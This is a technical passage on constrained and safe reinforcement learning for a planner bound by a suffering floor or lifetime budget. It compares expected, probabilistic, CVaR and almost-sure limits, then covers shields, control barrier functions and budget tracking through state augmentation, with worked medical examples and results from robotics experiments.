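A cap on expected suffering puts no limit on what any one person may suffer. A planner meets a cap of 10 if nine people in ten suffer nothing and the tenth suffers 100. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the same numbers to show how a policy can look safe on average. The rarer the bad outcome, the worse it can be, so the same cap lets one person in a thousand suffer 10,000. Capping expected suffering in each period doesn't help, because a cap of 4 still allows one person in ten to suffer 40 in every period.

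The argument from compensation doesn't extend to the expected cap, because the person who suffers 100 gets none of the benefit. This is true even if the cap is a fair gamble, as someone might argue. If nobody knows who the tenth person will be, everyone faces the same risk, and many people would accept a small risk of harm for a large enough benefit. McMahan and Zhu (2023) similarly point out in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a car can't run on petrol it was expected to have but doesn't.

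A cap on expected total suffering can allow some people to suffer with certainty, because the expected total usually averages over people's starting conditions as well as what happens to them afterwards. Suppose one patient in ten has a rare disease, and the planner's policy always leaves these patients with 100 units of suffering and the others with none. The average is still 10, although anyone could have predicted who would suffer. A designer can prevent this by applying the cap separately to each starting condition, but patients with the same condition would still face a gamble.

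*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of budget in a small problem. At each step, the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. With an almost-sure cap of 5 on total damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always exactly 5.

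For a cap of 5 on expected damage, Castellano and colleagues use a policy that ignores the past and goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage also averages 5 but varies widely. One run in six ends at once with no damage, while about 33 per cent exceed 5 and about 2 per cent exceed 20. The 33 per cent figure is the probability of going left six times in a row, (5/6)^6.

Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so guaranteeing the cap in every life doesn't reduce the average reward here, though the agent has to keep track of the damage so far. The policy that always stops at 5 also satisfies the expected cap, but the expected cap gives the planner no reason to prefer it.

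A designer could try to make breaches rare by lowering the expected cap, but McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting loss of reward can be arbitrarily large. In the left-or-right problem, lowering the expected cap to about 0.87 means that the policy that ignores the past exceeds the limit of 5 in only 1 per cent of runs, and its average reward also falls from 5 to 0.87.

### Small risks over a long life

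Limits on probability can mislead too, if they apply to each period separately. Suppose someone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling below the floor on any given day. Over 80 years, or 29,200 days, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.9999^29,200 ≈ 0.95,

if the days are independent. A daily risk that sounds negligible makes a breach almost certain.

The high-probability limit in the table, known as a joint chance constraint, avoids this problem because it covers all the periods together. With δ = 0.01, each person has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting through life without a breach.

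The result for separate days depends heavily on the days being independent. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 is below the floor every day and everyone else never is. The daily risk and the average number of bad days per person, 2.92, are the same as in the independent case, where almost everyone has a few bad days. A joint chance constraint with δ = 0.01 forbids the independent case but permits the one where a few people are always below the floor. This is an uncomfortable result, and it arises because the constraint limits the share of lives that contain a breach, however long each breach lasts.

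The joint probability is also hard to handle, because it depends on the whole path. A common shortcut is the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P[a breach in any period] ≤ P[a breach in period 0] + … + P[a breach in period T].

This holds whether or not the periods are independent. The sum on the right is also the expected number of breaches, so a planner that keeps the expected number at or below δ satisfies the joint constraint. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of no breach in 29,200 days by this method, it must keep the average daily risk below about 1 in 2.9 million.

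The shortcut is stricter than necessary. It rejects the case in which the bad days fall on one person in 10,000, because the expected number of breaches is 2.92, far above 0.01. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on what this extra strictness can cost. If the planner can use any policy that depends on the current state, the best value under the shortcut falls short of the best value under the joint constraint by at most

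λδT/(T + 1),

where λ is the rate at which the best value rises as the required share of safe periods falls. The loss is small if the designer accepts little risk and safety is easy to achieve. But λ depends on δ, and where safety is hard to achieve it can be large.

Newer methods can work with the joint constraint directly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies under limits on whole paths, such as a cap on the chance of any collision, and run them on a small drone and a humanoid robot. Their theory allows some violation because the algorithm has to estimate the constraint from samples. The robot experiments also don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

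The probability in a "high-probability guarantee" may also refer to the learning process rather than to a person's life, as it does in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent tries while learning keeps its expected cost within the cap. Each of those policies could still leave one person in ten with 100 units of suffering.

Risks add up across people as well as across days. If ten million people each have a 1 per cent chance of a breach, about 100,000 of them will experience one. To be 99 per cent sure that nobody does, a designer using the union bound would have to set δ at one in a billion.

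### The average of the worst cases

A chance constraint ignores the size of a breach. An alternative caps conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming set α at 0.1, running each policy 100 times and averaging the ten worst runs. If nine people in ten suffer nothing and the tenth suffers 100, the mean is 10 and the CVaR at this α is 100. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome. By choosing α, a designer can therefore set a limit anywhere between one on the average and one that holds almost surely.

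The next table applies four limits to total suffering, each with a cap of 10.

| Who suffers | Average at most 10 | At most 1% of people exceed 10 | Worst tenth average at most 10 | Nobody exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone suffers 10 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| One in 100 suffers 100, the rest nothing | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| One in 100 suffers 1,000, the rest nothing | passes | passes | fails | fails |
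| One in ten suffers 100, the rest nothing | passes | fails | fails | fails |

The third row would still satisfy the chance constraint if the unlucky person suffered a million, but the average would then exceed its cap. CVaR responds to severity more strongly than the average does. With α = 0.1, a rare outcome can be only a tenth as bad as a cap on the average would allow. CVaR still sets no maximum, because the suffering it permits grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Where certainty is impossible, combining a joint chance constraint with a CVaR cap seems better than using either alone, since the chance constraint limits how many people fall below the floor and the CVaR cap limits how badly they fare.

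The gap between averages and worst cases also appears in experiments with simulated robots. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained 175 policies on five tasks, and 18 of them met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst 5 per cent of runs. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on navigation tasks with a budget of 25. In the worst tenth of runs, costs were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The exception had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

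### What strict guarantees cost

Wachi and colleagues expect almost-sure limits to provide more safety and usually less reward. The left-or-right problem shows that such a limit can leave reward unchanged, but reward can also drop suddenly when the limit is tightened slightly. Suppose a patient can have either an early operation, with total welfare of 46 and suffering of 8, or the steady option, with total welfare of 20 and no suffering. An almost-sure budget of 8 permits the operation. If the budget falls to 7.9, the planner has to choose the steady option, and total welfare drops by 26. McMahan and Zhu prove that, in general, a slight change in an almost-sure budget can have this effect.

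Under an expected budget of 7.9, the planner could instead hold a lottery in which 79 out of 80 patients have the operation. Average welfare would fall only to about 45.7. But everyone who had the operation would still suffer 8, so the lottery would protect only the one patient in 80 who didn't have it, and that patient would miss out on the better life. *ProSh* (2025) gives another example, in which the best policy under an expected cap of 0.5 is to choose between two actions by a fair coin toss, although one of them can lead to a cost above the cap. Almost-sure budgets never require such lotteries. McMahan and Zhu show that for every randomised policy that keeps the budget, some deterministic policy also keeps it and earns at least as much.

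In experiments, controlling the worst cases sacrifices far more reward in some tasks than in others. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on robots moving among dense hazards, reward approached zero, while the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130, against a budget of 25. They tried four approaches, including one in which the agent observes how much of its budget remains.

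Results were much better in simulated running and hopping. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, Tetteh and Fleming's tail-aware method achieved a reward of 2,868 with no cost even in the worst tenth of runs. A standard method achieved 3,255, but had a cost of 597 in its worst tenth. The tail-aware method was therefore safer, with about 12 per cent less reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was safer and also achieved a higher reward, 2,877 against 1,164.

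Tetteh and Fleming suggest that worst cases are controllable when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. Such runs were common in running and hopping but rare or absent in navigation. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, and most results rest on three training runs, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a planner under a strict suffering floor should give up little where it has good options that leave nobody in agony, and a great deal where most of the gains depend on someone's suffering.

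Some of the reward that seems to be lost to safety is lost because of the particular algorithm used. In Hou and colleagues' version of the Hopper task, the highest-scoring method achieved a reward of 3,498, with a cost of 0.099 per step in its worst runs. Their own method reduced that cost to 0.013 but achieved a reward of only 773. A third method, which targets the worst cases directly, achieved 3,129 with a cost of 0.016, so most of the lost reward was avoidable.

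No method did as well on Ant, a four-legged robot. Compared with the highest-scoring method, the one with the lowest worst-case cost reduced that cost by 91 per cent but also scored 80 per cent lower. These figures are rough because Hou and colleagues tested each policy in 20 runs, which makes the "worst 5 per cent" a single run. None of the methods guarantees that every run will be safe.

Requiring certainty is especially demanding for a lifetime floor, because people can die early. A patient who has the early operation but dies straight after the first period has a total of −8. If there is any chance of this, the operation fails an almost-sure lifetime floor at 0. Yet if the chance is 1 per cent and she otherwise lives through all ten periods, her expected total is still about 45.5. Late agony passes the almost-sure floor, because a death at any point leaves a positive total. The almost-sure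 version therefore favours putting agony at the end of life, for reasons unrelated to how bad the agony is. A suffering budget of 10 avoids this result, because the patient's suffering never exceeds 8, whenever she dies.

With a momentary floor, the problem is instead that the planner may reach a state where every action breaches the floor. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety on average doesn't suit tasks such as driving a Mars rover, where one failure can be catastrophic. To keep every step safe, they assume that the best policy always stays some margin below the limit and that the agent can make an emergency stop, which returns it to a safe starting state. Even then, the agent has to learn which actions are dangerous, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

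Medicine often has no emergency stop, because a disease may cause agony whether or not the planner treats it. In that case, no policy can keep the patient above the floor with certainty. The designer then has to accept some δ above zero or limit the guarantee to suffering that the planner's own actions cause. The second option keeps the guarantee strict, but it would let a planner withhold a painful treatment even when the untreated disease would be more painful.

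## Keeping every step above the floor: shields and control barrier functions

A planner that checks only the next period can still break a momentary floor. A patient may be above the floor today but so ill that every available treatment could lead below it tomorrow. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before it reaches the edge.

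The planner has to identify the states from which it can stay above the floor permanently, not just the states that are above the floor now.

### Finding the points of no return

Call the set of those states K. A state belongs to K if its welfare is at or above the floor and the planner has at least one action there that is certain to lead to another state in K. This definition mentions K itself, but a simple algorithm finds the largest set that fits it:

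1. Start with every state whose welfare is at or above the floor.
2. Remove each state in which every action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In symbols,

K_0 = {s : w(s) ≥ f},

K_{n+1} = {s in K_n : for some action a, every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 is in K_n}.

Each round either removes at least one state or ends the process, so the algorithm always stops when there are finitely many states. It uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues call the set of remaining states the winning region because they treat the problem as a game between the planner and an environment that may do anything the model allows.

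The following disease has four states, and the floor is −4.

| State | Welfare | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | +6 | carry on | well, early illness |
| Early illness | −1 | treat | well |
| Early illness | −1 | wait | early illness, late illness |
| Late illness | −3 | treat | well, agony |
| Late illness | −3 | wait | agony |
| Agony | −8 | any | agony |

The algorithm starts with three states: well, early illness and late illness. It removes late illness in the first round because both treating and waiting can lead to agony. The second round removes nothing, since treatment returns people with early illness to health, and healthy people either stay well or develop early illness. K therefore contains well and early illness.

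Late illness is at −3, above the floor, so a planner that checked only the next period would let a patient with early illness wait. A planner that uses K has to treat the patient immediately, however small the chance that waiting causes harm.

Now suppose that the treatment is an operation that puts the patient at −8 for a period. The algorithm excludes the operation from the start, along with agony. It removes late illness in the first round and early illness in the second, because operating breaches the floor and waiting may lead to late illness. In the third round it removes the well state, because healthy people can fall ill. K is now empty, so the planner can't guarantee that even a perfectly healthy person will stay above −4.

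A reliable vaccine would bring the well state back into K, and the planner would then have to require vaccination. People already ill would remain outside K, and the planner would need a rule for choosing among breaches of the floor. An exception for useful ordeals would help more people. If the designer permits the operation for early illness, K again contains both the well and early-illness states.

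### Shields before and after the choice

A shield enforces K while the system runs. In each state, it permits only the actions that are certain to keep the system in K. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is as lenient as its model allows, blocking an action only if the model includes some course of events that would lead to a breach whatever the agent did next.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear, so the shield must track when the valve last moved. It blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit.

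A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses. It can also act after the choice and replace the action only if it is unsafe, so a designer can add this kind of shield to a finished system that wasn't built for one. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked one it permits.

When a shield replaces a dangerous action proposed by an agent that is still learning, the designer has to decide how to reward the agent. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, nothing trains it to stop proposing dangerous ones. A penalty discourages dangerous proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay in place after training in either case.

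They tested shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. These tests and the later experiments below show whether a method can keep a measurable quantity within bounds, but none of them involves human suffering.

The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no change in performance. In the larger grid world, only one agent found the best path, the one that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield overrode its choice.

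These guarantees depend on a simplified model of the environment, which must include every event that can happen. If some patients go straight from well to late illness and the model omits this, the shield's guarantee doesn't hold for them. The model may also include events that never happen, but then the shield blocks some harmless actions. Software can supply the model for a game, but not for a disease. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a tool that generates a model from a grid world with a single command.

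### Shields that allow some risk

Often no policy can guarantee that every step stays above the floor. If treatment for early illness fails once in a million times and leads to late illness, the algorithm removes the early illness state and then the well state, which leaves K empty. A probabilistic shield allows some risk and blocks an action only if it is too dangerous.

A common shield design rates each action by how much it raises the risk above the lowest level achievable from the current state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't keep the overall risk within a set limit. In one example, an agent has two choices at which it can accept an extra 10 per cent risk, and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk at the end. Accepting one extra risk brings the total to 19 per cent, and accepting both brings it to 27.1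 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, the agent may take the second extra risk only if it declined the first, but a shield that uses only the current state has no record of the first choice.

Memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which no shield can keep every policy within the limit without changing some policy that already meets it. In a medical version of their proof, a disease takes form A or form B with equal probability. For each form, the planner can choose a safe treatment or one that always ends in agony, and the limit on the risk of agony is 50 per cent. A policy that uses the harmful treatment for only one form meets the limit, but one that uses it for both exceeds it. When a patient with form A arrives, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done for form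 B. If it blocks the harmful treatment, it may change a policy that already meets the limit, but if it permits the treatment for both forms, a policy that uses it for both will always end in agony.

For a suffering floor, the shield should clearly block the treatment, since the policy meets the limit only by averaging over patients.

Heck and colleagues' shields first permit only the safest actions, then add others as long as the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a power-management problem, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9 per cent chance of reaching a bad state. An older probabilistic shield left that chance unchanged, even with a limit of 5 per cent. One of the new shields reduced it to 4.7 per cent and still permitted 84 per cent of the agent's actions.

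In a slippery corridor with a pit, a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk permitted only 2 per cent of a similar agent's actions. The new shield permitted about 20 per cent when the risk of falling into the pit was limited to 10 per cent. But the agent then fell in 10 per cent of the time, the most the limit allowed.

Some shields give weaker guarantees but are easier to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses one that permits an action if the agent can keep the risk over a fixed number of future steps below a limit. This shield ignores risks that the agent has already taken, so small risks can still add up over a life. If no action meets the limit, it permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

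Designers also rarely know the exact probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent when the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield permits it. The robust shield may block so much that the agent never collects the data that would show which actions are safe. The optimistic shield lets the agent take the risk and collect the data. Taking the risk does no harm in a simulator, but with patients it would expose some people to agony for the benefit of others.

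In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) measured how much this caution reduces reward. They sampled each action in each state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times and calculated a range for every transition probability, with 95 per cent confidence that all the ranges were correct. In Pacman, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, the robust shields achieved the required level of safety but earned less reward when there were few samples. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the ranges too wide to build a shield. Shields based on single best estimates of the probabilities often earned more reward, but they frequently missed the safety target with small and moderate samples. The safety figures are rough because each evaluation used only 15 runs.

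Samples alone can't show that something never happens. If none of 1,000 treated patients falls into agony, the risk could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

A shield can also learn the risk of a whole course of action without a complete model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a system to estimate the probability that a multi-step plan will finish safely. In simulated navigation, training was considerably safer with this shield than with one that judged single steps, and the agent performed the task equally well. A planner might judge a course of chemotherapy in the same way. However, if the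 learned estimate is wrong, the shield could permit a dangerous course.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The backward algorithm works through a list of states, but welfare and drug doses can vary continuously. Engineers face the same difficulty with a robot's position and speed, and they often use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the boundary and limits how fast that distance may shrink.

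For a momentary floor, the natural measure is the margin h_t = w_t − f. In the form that Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, use, the condition is

h_{t+1} ≥ (1 − α)h_t.

Here α is the largest share of the margin that a person may lose in one period. It is greater than 0 and at most 1. If h_t is not negative, then (1 − α)h_t is not negative, and so neither is h_{t+1}. Applying this repeatedly gives

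h_t ≥ (1 − α)^t h_0 ≥ 0,

so anyone who starts at or above the floor stays there.

If the floor is −4, a person's welfare is +6 and α = 0.2, the margin is 10. The next margin must be at least 8, which means welfare of at least +4. The margin after that must be at least 6.4, and after ten periods it must be at least 1.07. Welfare can drift towards the floor but can't cross it. If α is 1, the next margin only has to be non-negative, which is the same as the simple one-step check.

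This condition is stricter than the floor itself. At α = 0.2, it forbids an operation that takes someone from +6 to −3 for one period, although −3 is above the floor. The condition allows the operation only if α is at least 0.9. A low α prevents sudden falls, including some that would be worthwhile.

A function counts as a control barrier function only if, wherever it is non-negative, some available action meets the condition. In the illness example, w − f fails this test. Late illness has a margin of 1, so the next margin would have to be at least 0.8, but both actions can lead to agony, where the margin is −4. A function that equals +1 in well and early illness and −1 in late illness and agony would work. But to find it, the designer has to know where the point of no return is, which the backward algorithm calculates.

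The usual filter changes the planned action as little as possible. If the planner proposes û_t, the filter chooses the action u_t that minimises

‖u_t − û_t‖²

subject to h_{t+1} ≥ (1 − α)h_t and any limits on the action itself. When the next margin depends linearly on the action, this is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every step.

Suppose a planner proposes cutting someone's care by 5 hours, and each hour cut lowers the person's welfare at the next step by 1. With a margin of 10 and α = 0.2, the filter reduces the cut to 2 hours, the most that still leaves the required margin of 8. It would leave a proposed cut of 1 hour unchanged.

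The programme may have no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study cases where a safety condition conflicts with what the motors can do, and derive tests for where a solution exists. A health service has limits too, such as its number of nurses.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, relax the condition when the filter can't meet it:

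h_{t+1} ≥ (1 − α)h_t − ε, with ε ≥ 0.

Penalizing ε by a factor such as 10^12 keeps ε as small as possible, but small shortfalls can build up. If ε is 0.1 in every period and α is 0.2, the margin can fall towards −ε/α = −0.5, which is half a unit below the floor.

### Actions that take time to work

Some actions don't affect the next period. As *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a robot's controls often change its acceleration rather than its position directly. A drug may likewise take a week to relieve pain. If today's action first affects h_{t+2}, a condition on h_{t+1} can't help choose between actions.

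A higher-order barrier function handles the delay by applying the same limit twice. Let q_t be the amount by which the next margin exceeds its minimum:

q_t = h_{t+1} − (1 − α)h_t.

The original condition is q_t ≥ 0. To keep it true, the planner limits how fast q_t can shrink:

q_{t+1} ≥ (1 − α)q_t.

Today's action can affect q_{t+1}, because q_{t+1} depends on h_{t+2}. Written out in full, the new condition is

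h_{t+2} ≥ 2(1 − α)h_{t+1} − (1 − α)²h_t.

Suppose the margin is 10 now and will be 9 next period whatever the planner does. At α = 0.2, the margin in the following period must then be at least 14.4 − 6.4 = 8. If the planner's actions take one more period to affect the margin, the designer applies the limit a third time.

The guarantee covers only people who start with both h_0 and q_0 at or above zero. If a person's margin is about to fall from 10 to 7, q_0 is −1, so the guarantee doesn't apply even though the person is still far above the floor. With delayed treatments, how fast a person's welfare is falling matters as well as its current level.

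### Barrier filters in use

Cheng and colleagues tested filters on agents that were still learning. In one simulation, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The filter's initial model had the pendulum's mass and length wrong by 40 per cent, but the system estimated the resulting errors and allowed for uncertainty in those estimates. Agents with the filter never left the 1-radian range, while those without it exceeded it by a wide margin.

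In the other simulation, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. No filtered agent broke this limit. Without the filter, almost every trial had a collision, even late in training. One filtered agent never learned to drive well but still kept its distance, so its safety didn't depend on successful learning.

Early in training, the pendulum stayed at the edge of the permitted range because the filter corrected a poor controller only as much as necessary. A filter on a poor planner could similarly keep a person just above −4 for years.

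Making the smallest change at each step can also lead to more interference overall. Autenrieb and colleagues added an estimate of how much correction each action would later require. In simulations of a drone flying round two obstacles, this roughly halved total interference across 100 starting points. The barrier condition remained strict, so an error in the estimate could cause unnecessary interference but not remove the guarantee. A medical planner that used such an estimate might choose a mild treatment now over a drastic one later.

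*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and de Sa, 2025) applies the filter during training so that the agent learns to act safely without it. The paper tests the method on navigation tasks and a humanoid robot. Removing the filter after training simplifies the system, but safety then depends on what the agent has learned.

Mestres and colleagues also build safety into training, but they limit the risk over a whole run instead of filtering each action. In their November 2026 work, a humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second runs. While squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. It learned these movements with far fewer violations than with a standard method. A penalty for unsafe behaviour worked about as well for squatting, but only with the right weight, which varied greatly between tasks.

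Training with a direct limit on the probability of any breach tended to stall, possibly because each run gave only a yes-or-no signal. The experiments therefore used a smoother cost that adds up over the steps of a run. Limiting this cost only approximately limits the probability of a breach during the run. This may suit a robot that can practise in simulation, but a planner responsible for one patient would still need a way to respond when that patient's condition started to deteriorate.

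### Errors in the model and the measurements

Real robots don't follow their models exactly. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports ground-robot trials in which the barrier value occasionally fell slightly below zero, perhaps because of model errors or measurement noise. No guarantee applied at those moments, but the robot still avoided collisions because the designers had treated obstacles as larger than they were and the filter quickly corrected its course.

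*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) describes a similar near miss in one of three drone flights. The barrier value briefly became negative, and the drone's centre came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The drone had a radius of 0.22 metres, so its edge came within 3 centimetres of the obstacle. The designers had set the barrier at 0.35 metres to allow for such errors.

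A suffering floor can have a buffer too. If the measured margin may be wrong by up to e and the predicted next margin by up to d, the planner can require

predicted h_{t+1} − d ≥ (1 − α)(measured h_t + e).

With a measured margin of 10, e = 1, d = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the predicted margin must be at least 9.3 instead of 8. The buffer makes a breach less likely but rules out more actions. It works only if the designer knows how large the errors can be.

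Smoothing noisy measurements can make a safety filter less safe. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports tests in which smoothing the measurements before applying a higher-order barrier condition removed the current action from the condition, so the filter could no longer control the system and the safety rate was 0 per cent. Adding a spatial buffer raised the rate to 100 per cent but left the controls jittery. One version of the paper's own method also reached 100 per cent and cut the jitter by more than 99 per cent, but a slower-responding version reached only 92 per cent. A planner that averages pain scores over several weeks might likewise detect a sudden worsening too late.

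Errors can also hide a person's state. Suppose a test misses 5 per cent of early cases and untreated patients can reach late illness within one period. Up to 5 per cent of those who fall ill could then pass the point of no return while the shield still classifies them as healthy.

The next table shows what each kind of guarantee requires.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions about the model | Assumptions about noise and measurement |
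|---|---|---|---|
| Strict shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | no breach | it includes everything that can happen | the shield knows the relevant state |
| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | risk within a limit, with high confidence | the samples represent the real system, and the designer knows the possible transitions or a minimum probability | the shield knows the relevant state |
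| Basic barrier filter (Autenrieb and colleagues) | no breach from a permitted start | it predicts the next state exactly, and a suitable action always exists | no noise, and exact measurements |
| Filter that learns its errors (Cheng and colleagues) | no breach, with high probability | the designer supplies a valid safe set | prediction errors stay within the estimated bounds |
| Policy trained under a limit (Mestres and colleagues) | bounded violation of the limit during training, with high probability | training runs represent real use | enough runs, and estimates with limited bias |

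Every method in the table also assumes that the system can measure what it protects. Engineers can measure a robot's height directly, but a planner usually has to infer welfare from behaviour or self-reports. Infants can't report their pain, and adults often misremember it. These errors may all be in the same direction, and if they are, averaging more readings won't remove them. If a patient's measured welfare is always 3 units too high, a filter that keeps measured welfare at or above −4 could leave her true welfare at −7. Raising the filter's floor to −1 would protect her, but it would also rule out many moderately painful treatments for patients whose welfare was measured correctly.

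## Keeping a lifetime budget: memory added to the state

A planner can keep someone above a momentary floor by working from the person's current state. To keep them within a lifetime suffering budget, it must also account for how much they have already suffered, which the current state may not show.

Suppose a disease causes 0 or 1 unit of suffering in the first period, with equal probability, and then leaves every patient in the same condition. In the second period the planner can offer a treatment that brings a benefit of 10 and causes 1 unit of suffering. No patient's total suffering may exceed the budget, B = 1.

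A planner that looks only at the patient's condition in the second period can't tell the two groups apart. If it treats anyone, it may treat someone who has already suffered 1 unit, so it must never treat and gains nothing. A planner that has recorded the first period can treat the half who did not suffer then, and gains 5 on average. McMahan and Zhu use this example, with any benefit x in place of 10, to prove that a policy without memory can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

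If the budget only had to hold on average, the planner could toss a coin for each patient. It would again treat half of them and gain 5, and expected suffering would be exactly 1, but a quarter of the patients would suffer 2 units. With memory, the planner in this example gives the same number of treatments, but only to patients whose budgets still allow them.

The same problem arises in robotics. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes two routes through a hazardous area, each short enough to be safe. The routes cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing can spend too long in the hazard. The right move at the crossing therefore depends on how the robot got there.

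The usual solution is state augmentation, which adds a summary of the past to the state. For a suffering budget, the summary can be a single number.

### A budget as a limit on each period

Let η_t be the budget that remains at the start of period t. It starts at B and falls by the suffering in each period:

η_0 = B,

η_{t+1} = η_t − c_t.

So η_t equals B − (c_0 + … + c_{t−1}), and the condition

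c_t ≤ η_t

holds exactly when c_0 + … + c_t ≤ B. If the condition holds in every period, it holds in the last one, so the whole life stays within the budget. The reverse is also true. Suffering costs are never negative, so the running total never falls, and if the final total is within B, every earlier total was too.

A lifetime budget is therefore equivalent to a limit on each period that depends on the person's history. Wachi and colleagues prove this in Lemma 1 of their survey and conclude that an almost-sure budget is a special case of a per-step cap that changes over time. The sum in the printed lemma stops one step too early, but the proof uses the full sum. If the planner discounts suffering, it must also divide the remaining budget by γ after each period, which makes the budget grow.

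With B = 10, the remaining budget in the four paths is as follows.

| Path | At the start | After period 1 | After period 2 | After period 3 | After period 4 | After period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early operation | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronic | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | overspent | overspent |
| Late agony | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

In the chronic path, the budget permits the first three periods at −3 but forbids the fourth, although the fourth feels no worse than the first. A momentary floor at −4 would permit all four. Someone who thinks a person's claims depend on their whole life may welcome the budget's stricter treatment of the fourth period, because a person who has already suffered 9 units has a stronger claim to be spared the next 3.

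### Planning with a running total

The condition c_t ≤ η_t tests only whether the next period fits within the budget, so the planner also has to look ahead to later periods, as it does with a momentary floor.

McMahan and Zhu show how to do this for what they call anytime constraints, which require the running total of costs to stay within B at every step with probability one. They prove that the planner doesn't need the full history. The current state and the total so far are enough, because two patients in the same state with the same total have the same options from then on. The planner first lists the pairs of state and total that it might encounter:

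1. Start with the initial state and a total of 0.
2. For each pair on the list, find the actions that can't take the total above B, whatever happens.
3. For each of those actions, add every pair of next state and new total that could result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later period.

These pairs become the states of a new MDP. If the total so far is C, the probability of moving from (s, C) to (s′, C + c) is the probability of reaching s′ multiplied by the probability of cost c. The new MDP allows only the actions from step 2, so it needs no separate budget constraint, and any standard method can find the best policy. Working forwards keeps the number of pairs finite, whereas pairing each state with every conceivable total would make it infinite.

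The list can include dead ends, pairs where no action fits within the remaining budget. The planner finds them by working backwards from the last period. It gives each dead end a value of minus infinity, so it avoids any action that might lead there. If the starting pair also has a value of minus infinity, no policy can keep the budget.

A patient with the chronic disease can have the operation in any period. Each period of waiting adds 3 units of suffering. The operation adds 8, and every later period is at +6. The budget is 10, and the patient has ten periods to live.

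If the patient waits once, the total is 3, and operating next would raise it to 11, which is over the budget. The patient can then only keep waiting, which raises the total to 6 and then 9. In the fourth period, waiting would raise it to 12 and operating to 17, so the pair with a total of 9 is a dead end. Working backwards, the planner also rules out the totals of 6 and 3. It must therefore choose the operation in the first period, even though waiting once would stay within the budget.

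### How hard the planning is

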